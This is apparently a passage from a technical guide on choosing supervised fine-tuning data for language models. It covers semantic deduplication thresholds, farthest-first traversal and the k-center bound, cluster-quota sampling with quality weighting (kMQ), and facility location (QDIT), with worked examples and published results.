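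Even with embeddings, questions with different answers, such as "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?", may have nearly identical vectors. Frias's reversed instructions had the same problem. D4's embeddings also came from the last token of each document, so documents that ended in the same phrase tended to cluster together. Chat responses often share a closing line such as "Let me know if you need anything else", which could give unrelated answers similar embeddings.

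Developers may also repeat data deliberately. If a developer includes 500 versions of a behaviour, such as a stock refusal, to make sure the model learns it, deduplication undoes that decision. Some pretraining pipelines use repetition as information. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates, then repeats some of those documents according to how often they originally occurred.

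D4's last step, which discards the examples nearest the cluster centres, seems especially risky for fine-tuning. These typical examples are often the ordinary requests that users will make, and the earlier evidence on small subsets favoured coverage over spread. A developer has good reason to borrow D4's deduplication step, but very little reason to include the last one.

### What post-training teams do

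*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta selected fine-tuning data for Llama 3. Meta first scored each example for quality and difficulty, using language models and a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer). It then clustered complete dialogues with RoBERTa, a text encoder, and sorted each cluster by quality score × difficulty score. Going down each sorted list, Meta kept a dialogue only if its highest cosine similarity to the examples "seen so far" was below a threshold.

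This is SemDeDup with a different sorting order. It keeps the example with the highest combined score rather than the one farthest from the centre. Multiplying the scores can lead to odd choices, such as keeping the lower-quality of two near-duplicates. If one scores 3 for quality and 1 for difficulty, and the other scores 2 and 3, the products are 3 and 6, so the second survives. Embedding the whole dialogue rather than only the prompt is sensible. The report does not give the threshold or the number of clusters, or specify whether "seen" includes dialogues already removed, which determines whether long chains of near-duplicates can collapse as they do in SemDeDup.

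More recent reports show no single standard. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes two-stage deduplication and length filtering for its fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) emphasizes where prompts come from and how to mix the sources. For its instruct model, Ai2 added new prompts to an older mixture and replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with ones from GPT-4.1.

*Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) gives the most detail. It embeds the prompts with Qwen3-Embedding 8B, groups them into 100 clusters and sets ε to 0.1. Unlike the original SemDeDup, it keeps the duplicates nearest the cluster centre. It runs this in NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-processing toolkit, which has SemDeDup built in.

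Semantic deduplication, removal of exact copies and response parsing reduced about 700,000 candidate prompts from one source to 645,232, a cut of about 8%. After further filters for subject and completeness, a rule against long shared openings reduced 111,643 examples to 93,570, a cut of 16%. The rule targets synthetic problems that differ only in a few names or numbers. *Fine-T2I* was designed to keep prompts that share a template, whereas this pipeline deliberately removes them. Both choices can be right, because a new number in a financial template may leave the reasoning unchanged, while a new detail in an image prompt changes the picture.

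Deduplicating by prompt would treat the three berry examples as copies. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, compares different fields depending on the task. For SFT, its exact-copy test compares the instruction and output together, so all three would pass. It also stores embeddings on disk so that new batches can't reintroduce examples accepted in earlier runs.

### Setting the threshold

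No value of ε suits every embedding model, because one model may give unrelated texts a similarity of 0.3 and another 0.7. Values used with different models therefore aren't directly comparable. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), on adapting a model to manufacturing text, used 0.15 with a small sentence encoder, while the financial pipeline used 0.1 with a much larger one. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), on cleaning web text for pretraining, existing systems typically apply a fixed similarity cutoff, such as 0.95, which is an ε of 0.05.

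Abbas and colleagues chose ε to reach a target dataset size. They tried two values on 10% of the clusters and interpolated between them. On LAION-440M, ε = 0.03 kept 72.1% of the data and ε = 0.07 kept 63.4%, so interpolation gives an ε of about 0.063 for a target of 65%. This is quick, but the target size determines what counts as a duplicate. If the pool contains few real duplicates, the method will remove useful examples to reach the target.

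For fine-tuning data, reading pairs is a better basis. The developer finds each example's nearest neighbour, sorts these pairs into bands of similarity and reads a random sample from each. For each pair, the reader asks whether a model would learn anything from the second example that it wouldn't learn from the first. The readings might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Cosine similarity | Redundant pairs out of 50 |
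|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 48 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 33 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 14 |

If the developer can accept one wrong removal in 20, the threshold should be 0.95, because about a third of the removals in the next band would be mistakes. Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate. Even if all 50 are redundant, the true error rate could be up to about 6%.

The sample should come from nearest neighbours rather than from all similar pairs, because large families of duplicates would dominate a sample of all pairs. A template with 1,000 copies produces about 500,000 pairs, while 1,000 separate examples with one duplicate each produce only 1,000. Capping the number of pairs from each cluster also helps. Reading each data source separately makes sense too, since a threshold that suits open-ended chat may remove nearly all of a set of translation exercises.

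Readers need to see both the prompt and the response, even if the embedding covers only the prompt. Pairs in which only one response refuses or expresses doubt need a separate sample, because a random sample will seldom include such rare behaviours. If many of those pairs have similarities above 0.95, lowering ε may not help, because real duplicates can have similarities in the same range.

*CuraWeb* found a hard similarity cutoff too coarse near the boundary and instead used a weighted vote for documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. This preserved more technical text.

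The right threshold may also depend on the model being trained. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning produce increasingly similar gradients. A paraphrase that teaches a small model something new may therefore be redundant for a larger one. This finding is about pretraining, but it is a reason to recheck a threshold before using it for a much stronger model.

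## Choosing by distance with farthest-first traversal

Deduplication usually leaves far more examples than the training budget allows. A developer who can train on only 10,000 examples may have to choose among hundreds of thousands that all differ. Farthest-first traversal chooses using only the distances between examples. It starts from any example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far.

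### The k-center problem

Farthest-first traversal gives an approximate answer to the k-center problem, which asks for the k examples with the smallest covering radius, the largest distance from any example to its nearest chosen one. For a pool x_1 to x_n, a distance d and a chosen set S, this radius is

r(S) = max over i of [ min over j in S of d(x_i, x_j) ]

Town planners face the same problem when they place k fire stations to minimize the longest distance from any house to its nearest station.

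The problem is NP-hard even for points in a plane, as Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, points out, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The greedy rule comes from Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*:

```
S = {first example}
for every example i:
    near[i] = distance from i to the first example
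while S has fewer than k examples:
    c = the example with the largest near[i]
    add c to S
    for every example i:
        near[i] = min(near[i], distance from i to c)
return S
```

The list called near makes the rule fast. It stores each example's distance to its nearest chosen example, so after a new pick the program only compares each example with that pick. Without the list, the program would compare every example with all the picks so far after each new one. For a million examples and 10,000 picks, the list cuts the number of comparisons about 5,000-fold.

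The largest number left in the list at the end is the covering radius, so it needs no extra computation. The first 1,000 of 10,000 picks are the same ones the rule would return for a budget of 1,000, so one run also gives the selection for every smaller budget.

### Why the radius is at most twice the best possible

Let r be the covering radius after k picks and OPT the smallest radius that any k examples could achieve. Gonzalez proved that r is at most 2 × OPT. The proof is short:

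1. Some example x lies at distance r from its nearest chosen example, so it is at least r away from all k of them.
2. At every step, x was available and was at least r from everything chosen so far. The rule always took the farthest example, so each pick was also at least r from the earlier picks.
3. The k chosen examples and x therefore make k + 1 examples, and every two of them are at least r apart.
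4. In the best possible subset, k centres cover the whole pool within OPT. With k + 1 examples and only k centres, at least two of the examples, u and v, must share a centre c.
5. The triangle inequality says that going from u to v by way of c can't be shorter than going directly. So d(u, v) ≤ d(u, c) + d(c, v) ≤ 2 × OPT. Since u and v are at least r apart, r ≤ 2 × OPT.

Wilson gives an example that reaches this limit. With the points 0, 1 and 2 and a budget of one, starting at 0 gives a radius of 2, while choosing 1 gives a radius of 1. Hochbaum and Shmoys proved in *A Best Possible Heuristic for the k-Center Problem* (1985) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor smaller than 2 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

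The picks are also well spread. Suppose the last pick was at distance s from the nearest of the k − 1 picks before it. Every example in the pool is then within s of one of those k − 1 picks, so any k examples must include two that share a nearest pick and are at most 2s apart. Farthest-first traversal is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best possible result for both the covering radius and the smallest distance between chosen examples. It has no such guarantee for facility location, which adds up distances over the whole pool.

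Step 5 fails for cosine distance, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the last add up to only 0.59. *Whispering Wisely* (2026) uses the rule with cosine distance to choose audio for fine-tuning a speech-recognition model, so it doesn't claim the factor of 2.

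Scaling every vector to length 1 and using Euclidean distance fixes this, because Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality. Equilbey (2026) notes in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* that both distances lead to the same picks. Since cosine distance grows with the square of Euclidean distance, the guarantee's factor of 2 becomes a factor of 4 in cosine distance.

### Outliers come early

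Suppose eight examples have one-dimensional embeddings: 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30. The budget is three, and the first pick is 0. The table shows the stored distances after each pick.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After picking 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
| After picking 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| After picking 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

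The largest distance in the first row is 30, so the first pick after 0 is the outlier. The other points are all nearer to 0 than to 30, so this pick doesn't reduce their distance to the nearest selected point. The next pick is 12, and the final covering radius is 3, the distance from the point 3 to 0. The best possible radius with three points is 2, which selecting 1, 11 and 30 achieves. Starting at 1 instead of 0 would also have given a radius of 2.

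The best subset also contains 30, since any subset without it has a covering radius of at least 18. The problem is therefore the goal of minimizing the covering radius, and a better algorithm for it wouldn't help. A subset with covering radius R must contain every example that lies farther than R from all others. If a pool of a million examples includes 2,000 that are isolated junk, all of them could end up in a subset of 10,000, whereas a random subset of that size would contain about 20.

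The same thing happens in the toy pool of recipes and code. Starting from the soup recipe, A, the rule picks the page of stray symbols and then two of the three code examples. It picks the refusal, B, fifth at the earliest, because B's prompt resembles A's.

In real fine-tuning data, an isolated vector may come from corrupted text or from a rare language, an unusual task or an unfamiliar fact, and we can't distinguish these cases by distance alone.

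Choosing outliers also leaves fewer picks for the rest of the data. Equilbey compared selection methods on 2,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. On average, images were farther from their nearest chosen image with farthest-first traversal than with random sampling.

Picking more examples shrinks the radius only slowly when vectors have many dimensions. Wilson ran the traversal on a million 100-dimensional MNIST vectors, and going from 1,000 picks to 5,000 reduced the radius from 2,039 to 1,759, or 14%. These figures suggest that a radius small enough to guarantee that a subset keeps both a refusal and a compliant answer would require a very large number of picks.

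### Cost and shortcuts

Each pick requires one distance per example, so picking k of n examples takes n × k distances. With 1,000,000 examples, 10,000 picks and vectors of 768 numbers, that is about 7.7 trillion multiply-adds. At four bytes per number, the vectors take about 3 GB, and the list of stored distances, one per example, takes 4 MB. A table of every pairwise distance would take 4 TB, so a program should not build one at this scale.

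Reading the vectors from memory probably takes longer than the arithmetic. Reading 3 GB for each of 10,000 picks adds up to about 30 TB, which takes roughly 15 seconds on a GPU that reads 2 TB per second. For most fine-tuning pools, the traversal should therefore take much less time than computing the embeddings.

Several shortcuts help with larger pools:

- **Shorter vectors.** Random projection from 768 numbers to 128 cuts both the arithmetic and the memory by a factor of six, at the price of slightly inaccurate distances.
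- **Compiled code.** fpsample is a small Rust library that runs the traversal from Python. According to max-div's *fpsample* page, part of another selection library's documentation, it handles about a million vectors. Some of its variants use a tree structure to avoid checking every example, but these are practical only below about nine dimensions, so embeddings need the plain variant.
- **A thinned pool.** Wilson first reduces the pool to a δ-cover, a subset that has a member within distance δ of every example, and runs the traversal on that. The final radius is at most 2 × OPT + δ.

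In Wilson's tests on two large datasets, the δ-cover kept about 2% of the points. The traversal ran about 50 times faster, and the radius grew by 2.7% to 10.7%. That speed-up doesn't include the time to build the cover, which could easily be longer than the time saved. On the MNIST vectors, building the cover could take nearly 20 billion comparisons, while the traversal with 5,000 picks takes 5 billion.

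A developer who has deduplicated the pool may already have the cover, though. Wilson builds it by going through the points in order and keeping each one that is farther than δ from every point kept so far, and the corrected form of SemDeDup does the same. With ε = 0.05 and vectors of length 1, the points SemDeDup keeps are a δ-cover with δ = √0.1, or about 0.32.

Running the traversal on a random tenth of the pool takes even less compute. Every example in the sample lies within 2 × OPT of a pick, where OPT is the best radius for the whole pool, but this guarantee doesn't cover examples outside the sample. Sampling also drops about nine tenths of the outliers, which helps if they are junk but hurts if they are the only examples of a behaviour.

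### The link to training loss

Many papers that use this rule cite Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, who connected the covering radius to a model's loss. They were working on active learning, in which a developer has many unlabelled images and must decide which ones to pay people to label. They wanted a model trained on the chosen images to do about as well on the rest of the pool. Under certain assumptions, with probability at least 1 − γ,

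|average loss on the pool − average loss on the subset| ≤ r (λ_ℓ + λ_η L C) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here r is the covering radius, L is the largest possible loss, C is the number of classes and n is the size of the pool. λ_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and λ_η limits how fast the probability of each label can change.

The proof compares each pool image with a chosen image at most r away, where the model's loss is zero. Moving that far can raise the loss by at most λ_ℓ r. It can also change the probability of each of the C labels by at most λ_η r, and each such change adds at most L times its size to the loss. The last term accounts for random variation and is small for a large pool, about 0.001 with L = 1, γ = 0.05 and a million examples.

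Choosing different images changes only r in this formula, so Sener and Savarese chose images to make r small. The assumptions behind this argument fit language-model fine-tuning badly.

Sener and Savarese assume that the model has zero loss on the chosen subset, which they say is not entirely realistic. In SFT, the loss on a response is zero only if the model gives every token a probability of 100%. If it gave each token of a 200-token response a probability of 99%, the total loss would still be about 2.

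Equilbey shows that the proof needs an even stronger condition, zero loss for every label that could have occurred. That is impossible when a prompt has several reasonable responses, like the three for the question about red berries, because a model can't give each of them a probability of 1. Equilbey also gives an example where the bound fails without this condition. If every label is a coin flip and the model always predicts the one label it was trained on, its training loss is zero and the bound is close to zero, but the model is wrong on half of the pool.

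Sener and Savarese's result assumes a smooth loss with a maximum, but SFT uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a probability, which has no upper limit. They proved the result for a different loss and acknowledge that the theory doesn't extend to cross-entropy, although they used it in their experiments. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" barely moved the embedding, but a model that handles one instruction well could do very badly on the other.

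**Labels that vary smoothly.** In image classification, a label is one of perhaps ten classes, but in SFT it is an entire response. Even if every response were a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of classes C would be 100,000 and the bound would be useless. Equilbey proves a version without C, but it requires each chosen example to have only one possible label. If the embedding covers only the prompt, the berry examples violate the smoothness assumption completely, because their responses differ while the distance between their embeddings is zero.

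The bound does poorly even on images. Equilbey calls it informative if it is below the largest possible loss, since the loss can never exceed that maximum anyway. With C removed, the version that uses the covering radius can be informative only when the radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest images of different classes. To reach a radius that small, farthest-first traversal had to choose 54% of a set of 1,297 digit images, and 88% to 93% of the MNIST images, depending on the distance measure. With C included, it would have had to choose every image.

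Equilbey also checked whether subsets with smaller radii had smaller gaps in loss, since even a loose bound could rank subsets correctly. On one set of images they usually did at larger budgets, and on another they usually didn't. The experiments used at most 148 labelled images and mostly linear models, so they don't rule out that the radius is a better guide for large networks. But together with the mismatched assumptions, these results are a good reason to treat farthest-first traversal as a heuristic when fine-tuning a language model, even if a paper cites a theorem to support it.

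Part of the proof may still be useful. Equilbey derives a bound from two averages, one of which is the share of pool examples whose nearest chosen example has a different label. Nobody can compute that share in active learning, where the labels are missing, but an SFT pool already contains its responses, so a developer can tag each one as complying, refusing or abstaining and count the mismatches. In the toy pool with A and E chosen, the refusal B and the clarifying question G are both nearest to a compliant example, so the share is 2 in 7. The count should be separate for each behaviour, because if refusals are 0.1% of the pool, losing all of them changes the overall share by only 0.1 percentage points.

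### MoDS and DiverseEvol

Two projects brought the rule to instruction data in 2023. Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, combined it with quality filtering:

1. A reward model scores every example, and only those above a threshold remain.
2. Farthest-first traversal picks a seed set, using BERT embeddings of the instructions.
3. The developer fine-tunes a model on the seed set and has it answer all the remaining high-quality instructions.
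4. The same reward model scores those answers. Farthest-first traversal then picks a second set from the instructions that the model answered badly.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model again on both sets together.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 + 500 examples chosen from the 52,002 in Alpaca, an early public set of machine-written instructions. GPT-4 compared this model with one trained on all of Alpaca, using 1,030 test instructions from five collections. The model trained on 1,000 examples won 589 comparisons, tied 255 and lost 186. The researchers also chose 1,000 + 3,000 examples from a larger mixture of 214,526, and the model trained on these clearly beat the one trained on the full mixture.

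It's hard to tell how much of this came from the traversal. Du and colleagues found that 1,000 examples chosen by the traversal beat 1,000 random ones from the same filtered pool. But 4,000 examples from the traversal alone did much worse than the 1,000 + 3,000 combination, so choosing instructions that the model handled badly also mattered. Their embeddings left out the responses, so the three berry examples would again have counted as copies.

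*Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiverseEvol, which repeats the selection as the model improves. It starts by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 100 random examples. Each round, it embeds the whole pool by averaging the fine-tuned model's hidden states, adds the 100 examples farthest from the current set, and fine-tunes the original LLaMA 7B again on the larger set. After ten rounds, the set has 1,100 examples.

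GPT-4 graded each model's answers against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores below are percentages of GPT-3.5 Turbo's total, with DiverseEvol listed first and training on the full pool second.

| Pool | Vicuna test | Koala test | WizardLM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,011 examples written by people | 79.69 / 73.84 | 62.29 / 57.90 | 62.94 / 58.73 |
| Self-Instruct, 52,002 examples from Text-Davinci-003 | 79.16 / 73.03 | 66.95 / 69.50 | 63.08 / 61.59 |
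| Self-Instruct, 52,002 examples from GPT-4 | 91.69 / 90.28 | 79.01 / 80.33 | 73.36 / 75.00 |

DiverseEvol beat random selection in all nine cases and the full pool in six. The comparison with the full pool unfairly favors DiverseEvol, because each of its scores is the best test result from up to eleven subset sizes, while the full pool had only one size. The advantage over the full pool also mostly disappears when the training responses come from GPT-4. This may be because a small subset helps partly by limiting how much the model learns from poor responses, which matters less when the responses are good.

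Wu and colleagues also tested diversity without the traversal. They drew equal-sized random subsets of Dolly with different Vendi scores, the measure behind G-Vendi, here computed from embeddings. Models trained on subsets with scores of 9 to 10 generally did better than those trained on subsets with scores of 3 to 4, often by more than 10 points. This is better evidence that diversity itself helps than the main results are, because the selection rule was the same throughout.

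Updating the embeddings seemed to help too. A model fine-tuned on 1,100 examples from Dolly scored 77.90 on the Vicuna test when the traversal picked the examples over ten rounds, compared with 73.21 when it picked them all at once. Using ten rounds requires nine extra rounds of fine-tuning and embedding.

The printed pseudocode for DiverseEvol may contain a mistake. Within a round, it measures distance only to examples from earlier rounds, not to those it has just picked. In the example with eight points, starting from 0 and adding three, farthest-first traversal picks 30, 12 and 3, while the printed version picks 30, 12 and 11. With 100 picks per round, the printed version could fill a whole round with near-copies of one outlier. If the experiments used it, their results understate how well farthest-first traversal can work.

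Both projects used models and judges that are now very old, and neither tested refusals or calibration. The rule is still used. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) adapts it to choose problems for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Remedies for outliers

The simplest remedy is to filter the pool before the traversal, as MoDS does. A quality filter removes corrupted text that the traversal would otherwise pick early. A developer can also remove isolated examples, for instance those whose tenth-nearest neighbour is unusually far away. This second filter is riskier because it also removes rare but valuable examples.

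*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics* multiplies each candidate's distance by a usefulness score, instead of applying a hard cutoff, and picks the candidate with the largest product. In the eight-point example, suppose 30 has a score of 0.2 and every other point has a score of 1. After 0, the products for 12 and 30 are 12 and 6, so the rule picks 12. The outlier, 30, is then 18 from its nearest pick, and its product of 3.6 is larger than the next candidate's 3, so it is picked third instead of second. Its score would have to be below 1/6 to keep it from being picked third, so multiplying helps only if bad examples get very low scores.

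K-center with outliers instead allows the subset to leave a fixed number of examples uncovered and minimises the radius over the rest. If one of the eight points may stay uncovered, choosing 0, 2 and 11 leaves 30 uncovered and gives a radius of 1. Sener and Savarese allowed one example in 10,000 to stay uncovered and used an integer-programming solver to improve on the greedy result. With 50,000 images, the whole procedure took about six minutes, compared with under two for computing the distances and running the greedy rule. They report a small but significant gain in accuracy. However, the solver needs a variable for every pair of examples, so a pool of a million would require a trillion variables.

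Running the ordinary traversal and then discarding the outliers is not a good substitute. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026), on clustering with balanced groups, notes that the traversal is quite likely to choose centres that turn out to be outliers. Discarding them wastes those picks, so the developer has to run the traversal again on the cleaned pool.

Density-based methods give crowded regions more weight. *Density Matters* (2023), on choosing images to label for segmentation, criticises Sener and Savarese's bound for considering only the farthest points. As Equilbey describes it, the replacement assigns each pool example to its nearest chosen one, averages the distances within each group, and uses the largest average. In a group of 1,000 examples, one outlier at distance 18 raises the average by only 0.018, so there is little reason to choose it.

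Greedy k-medoids uses the average distance from the pool to the chosen set instead of the maximum, and adds whichever example reduces that average most. This is facility location stated in distances. In Equilbey's tests it gave higher accuracy than random sampling on both image sets, under every distance tried. Sener and Savarese found k-medoids ineffective on their larger image sets and thought it neglected the tails of the data. Both results may be right, since Equilbey's subsets were much smaller, and small subsets gain more from typical examples.

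Minimizing average distance can still select outliers. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which selects examples within each training batch, shows that facility location picks the noisiest ones in that setting. A chosen outlier covers itself at distance zero, which removes a large distance from the total. If 2 and 11 are already chosen from the eight points, adding 30 reduces the total by 19, while adding 0 reduces it by only 2. The problem is worst in small batches, because in a large pool one pick in a dense region can bring thousands of examples slightly closer and reduce the total by far more than 19. The paper's remedy is to stop examples from covering themselves. Adding 30 then doesn't reduce the total, because no other point is nearer to 30 than to 11.

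None of these methods can distinguish junk from a rare behaviour that the model needs to learn, but a developer can by reading the examples. This takes fairly little reading because the traversal tends to pick the most isolated examples first. The developer can run it once, read the first few hundred picks, delete the corrupted ones, set aside the rare but useful ones to include regardless of distance, and run it again.

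## Choosing by cluster and weighing in quality

Farthest-first traversal doesn't account for how many examples lie in each part of the pool, so one stray vector can get as many picks as a group of a thousand ordinary requests. Sampling from clusters does account for this. The developer groups the vectors with k-means, gives each cluster a quota (the number of examples to take from it) and draws that many at random. An outlier usually shares a cluster with ordinary examples and is no more likely to be drawn than they are.

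### Dividing the budget between clusters

Suppose k-means finds clusters of 900, 90 and 10 examples, and the budget is 30. The choice of quota rule makes a large difference:

| Quotas | Cluster of 900 | Cluster of 90 | Cluster of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All of these follow one formula. If cluster j holds n_j examples and the budget is k,

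quota_j = k × n_j^a / Σ n_i^a

where a is 1 for proportional quotas, 1/2 for square-root quotas and 0 for equal ones.

Proportional quotas suit a pool whose mix already resembles what users will ask. They give each subject the same share as random sampling does on average, but without the random variation. The smallest cluster's quota here is 0.3 of an example, which rounds to zero. In a pool with 1,000 clusters that small, they would lose 300 examples in total to rounding, so it is better to give each a 30% chance of one pick.

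Equal quotas make sense when the clusters correspond to equally important tasks and their sizes only reflect how much data someone happened to collect. But the subset then takes all ten examples from the smallest cluster, including any bad ones. With a budget of 60, the quota would be 20, twice what that cluster holds.

Square-root quotas are a compromise, but they also minimize total error under simple assumptions. Suppose users' requests fall into the clusters in proportion to n_j, and the model's error on a cluster is inversely proportional to m_j, the number of training examples from it. The total error is then Σ n_j / m_j, which is smallest when m_j is proportional to √n_j. For the clusters above, square-root quotas give a total of about 61, compared with 100 for both equal quotas and unrounded proportional ones. The assumption about error is crude, since a pretrained model may need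 very few examples of a task it can already partly do. If error falls more slowly, as 1/√m_j, the best exponent for n_j is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

Size also doesn't measure how varied a cluster is. Survey statisticians account for variation with Neyman allocation, which multiplies each group's size by its standard deviation. If the cluster of 900 were mostly one template and only a tenth as varied as the others, the rule would give quotas of 14, 14 and 2.

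A single refusal among the 900 examples still has only a 3% chance of being selected with proportional quotas, 2.3% with square-root quotas and 1.1% with equal quotas, unless the developer also groups the examples by behaviour label.

### Weighting the draws by quality

*Diversify and Conquer* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines cluster quotas with quality scores in a method called kMQ. The method embeds each prompt together with its response, gives each cluster a quota proportional to its size, and fills the quota by random sampling that favours examples with higher quality scores. The scores therefore affect which examples are picked from a cluster, but not how many.

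They also tried an iterative version, which spends the budget over three rounds:

1. Select a third of the budget and fine-tune the model on it.
2. Have the model answer the prompts it has just trained on.
3. Score the original responses and the model's answers with a reward model, and average the difference for each cluster.
4. Multiply each cluster's weight by its share of these averages, and select the next third with the new weights.

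A large difference means that the training responses are still better than the model's own, so the model can learn more from that cluster. A cluster of poor responses has a small difference, so its weight decreases.

The weights compound quickly. If three clusters start with equal weights and have average differences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares become 60%, 30% and 10%. If the same differences recur in the next round, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. A cluster of refusals could shrink this way if the reward model scores a compliant answer above the refusal in the data, though the experiments didn't test this.

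Yu and colleagues selected 10,000 of the 196,000 examples in WizardLM, a public set of machine-written instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The scores are averages over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, mathematics and code.

| Selection | Average |
|---|---|
| k-center | 42.7 |
| Random | 43.8 |
| Nearest to each cluster centre | 44.6 |
| Random draws from clusters | 45.2 |
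| kMQ | 46.2 |
| Iterative kMQ | 46.9 |

The paper's main result is a 7% relative gain over random selection, or 3.1 points in absolute terms. Clustering alone accounts for 1.4 of those points, although that result uses the number of clusters that scored best. Selection by k-center, the objective behind farthest-first traversal, did worse than random selection both here and on Alpaca.

The iterative version's advantage doesn't always transfer to other models. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the examples they had selected with Llama 2, it averaged 61.2 with kMQ, 59.9 with random selection and 59.6 with the iterative subset. On Mistral 7B the iterative version was still the best, at 55.3 against 54.5 for kMQ. All of these models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the iterative version's failure on Llama 3 is a reason to prefer kMQ, which is simpler.

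### How many clusters to make

The number of clusters mattered more than the iteration. With kMQ and everything else unchanged, Yu and colleagues found:

| Clusters | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 44.3 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

The paper reports 43.0 for 8,192 clusters, but the six scores it lists average 44.0. With 2,048 clusters, a single round of selection did better than the iterative version in the main comparison. With 256, it did slightly worse than random selection. Each setting has only one score, so some of this variation is probably noise.

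If there are too few clusters, each one mixes several subjects, and weighting by quality can then favour one subject over another. If there are too many, junk can end up in clusters of its own. Yu and colleagues found that finer clustering produced a larger share of clusters with low average quality. Strictly proportional quotas would give junk the same share of the budget however finely k-means divided it, but quality scores could no longer steer the selection away from junk as they can in a mixed cluster, because a cluster of pure junk contains nothing better to pick. A rule that guarantees each cluster at least one pick makes this worse. With only one pick per cluster, which Pandia and colleagues drew at random, a quality score could only be used to choose among close neighbours.

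The silhouette score can help choose the number of clusters without training any models. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 for a bad fit to 1 for a good one. The average silhouette was highest at 2,048 clusters, which also gave the best model. Across all eight settings, the rank correlation between silhouette and test average is about 0.7, so the score is a useful but imprecise guide. It was higher at 8,192 clusters than at 1,024, but the resulting model was 2.6 points worse.

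The best number also varies between pools. When Yu and colleagues selected 5,000 examples from Alpaca, 64 clusters did better than 256 or 1,024.

### Facility location and QDIT

Clusters have hard boundaries, and two examples on either side of one can be closer to each other than to most of their own clusters. Facility location needs no boundaries. For a chosen set S it computes

F(S) = Σ over v in the pool of [ max over a in S of sim(a, v) ]

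where sim is similarity. With distances, the aim is the smallest total. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses F as the diversity half of a method called QDIT.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the usual method is greedy and always adds the example that increases F most. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for functions of this kind the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an example adds no more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set:

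1. Let OPT be the score of the best k examples. Adding all of them to the current set S would raise its score to at least OPT.
2. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least OPT − F(S). At least one of the k examples must therefore close 1/k of the gap by itself.
3. The greedy pick gains at least as much as that example.
4. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is never more than 1/e, or 37%.

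This guarantee requires nonnegative similarities. If an embedding model gives even unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7, the guarantee rules out nothing, because any single example already scores at least 70% of the maximum. The guarantee also applies only to total similarity and doesn't keep total distance within any fixed factor of the best possible.

Facility location also sets quotas implicitly. Suppose the clusters are equally wide and their examples fill D dimensions evenly. The typical distance from an example to the nearest of its cluster's m picks is then proportional to m^(−1/D), and the total distance is smallest when each cluster's quota is proportional to n^(D/(D+1)), where n is the cluster's size. In one dimension, this is the square-root rule. In ten dimensions, the clusters of 900, 90 and 10 would get about 26, 3 and 0.4 examples, which is nearly proportional to their sizes.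 A small cluster far from everything else will often get one pick, because leaving it out adds several long distances to the total, but probably not many more.

The greedy method is slow because measuring one candidate's gain means comparing it with the whole pool. A common shortcut is to store each candidate's last known gain. Gains can only shrink, so a candidate whose stored gain is already too small to be chosen doesn't need to be rechecked. Another shortcut is to consider only a random sample of candidates at each step, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

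*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* measures quality with a language model's ratings or with a model trained on human preferences. The simplest way to trade quality q off against coverage is to add the example with the largest value of

(1 − α) × (gain in F) + α × q

With α = 0 this selects only for coverage, and with α = 1 it ranks examples by quality. With a fixed α in between, later picks depend more and more on quality, because gains in coverage shrink as the subset fills up while quality scores don't.

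QDIT embeds only the instructions, so among the three berry examples the quality score alone would decide which behaviour the model learns.

### Determinantal point processes

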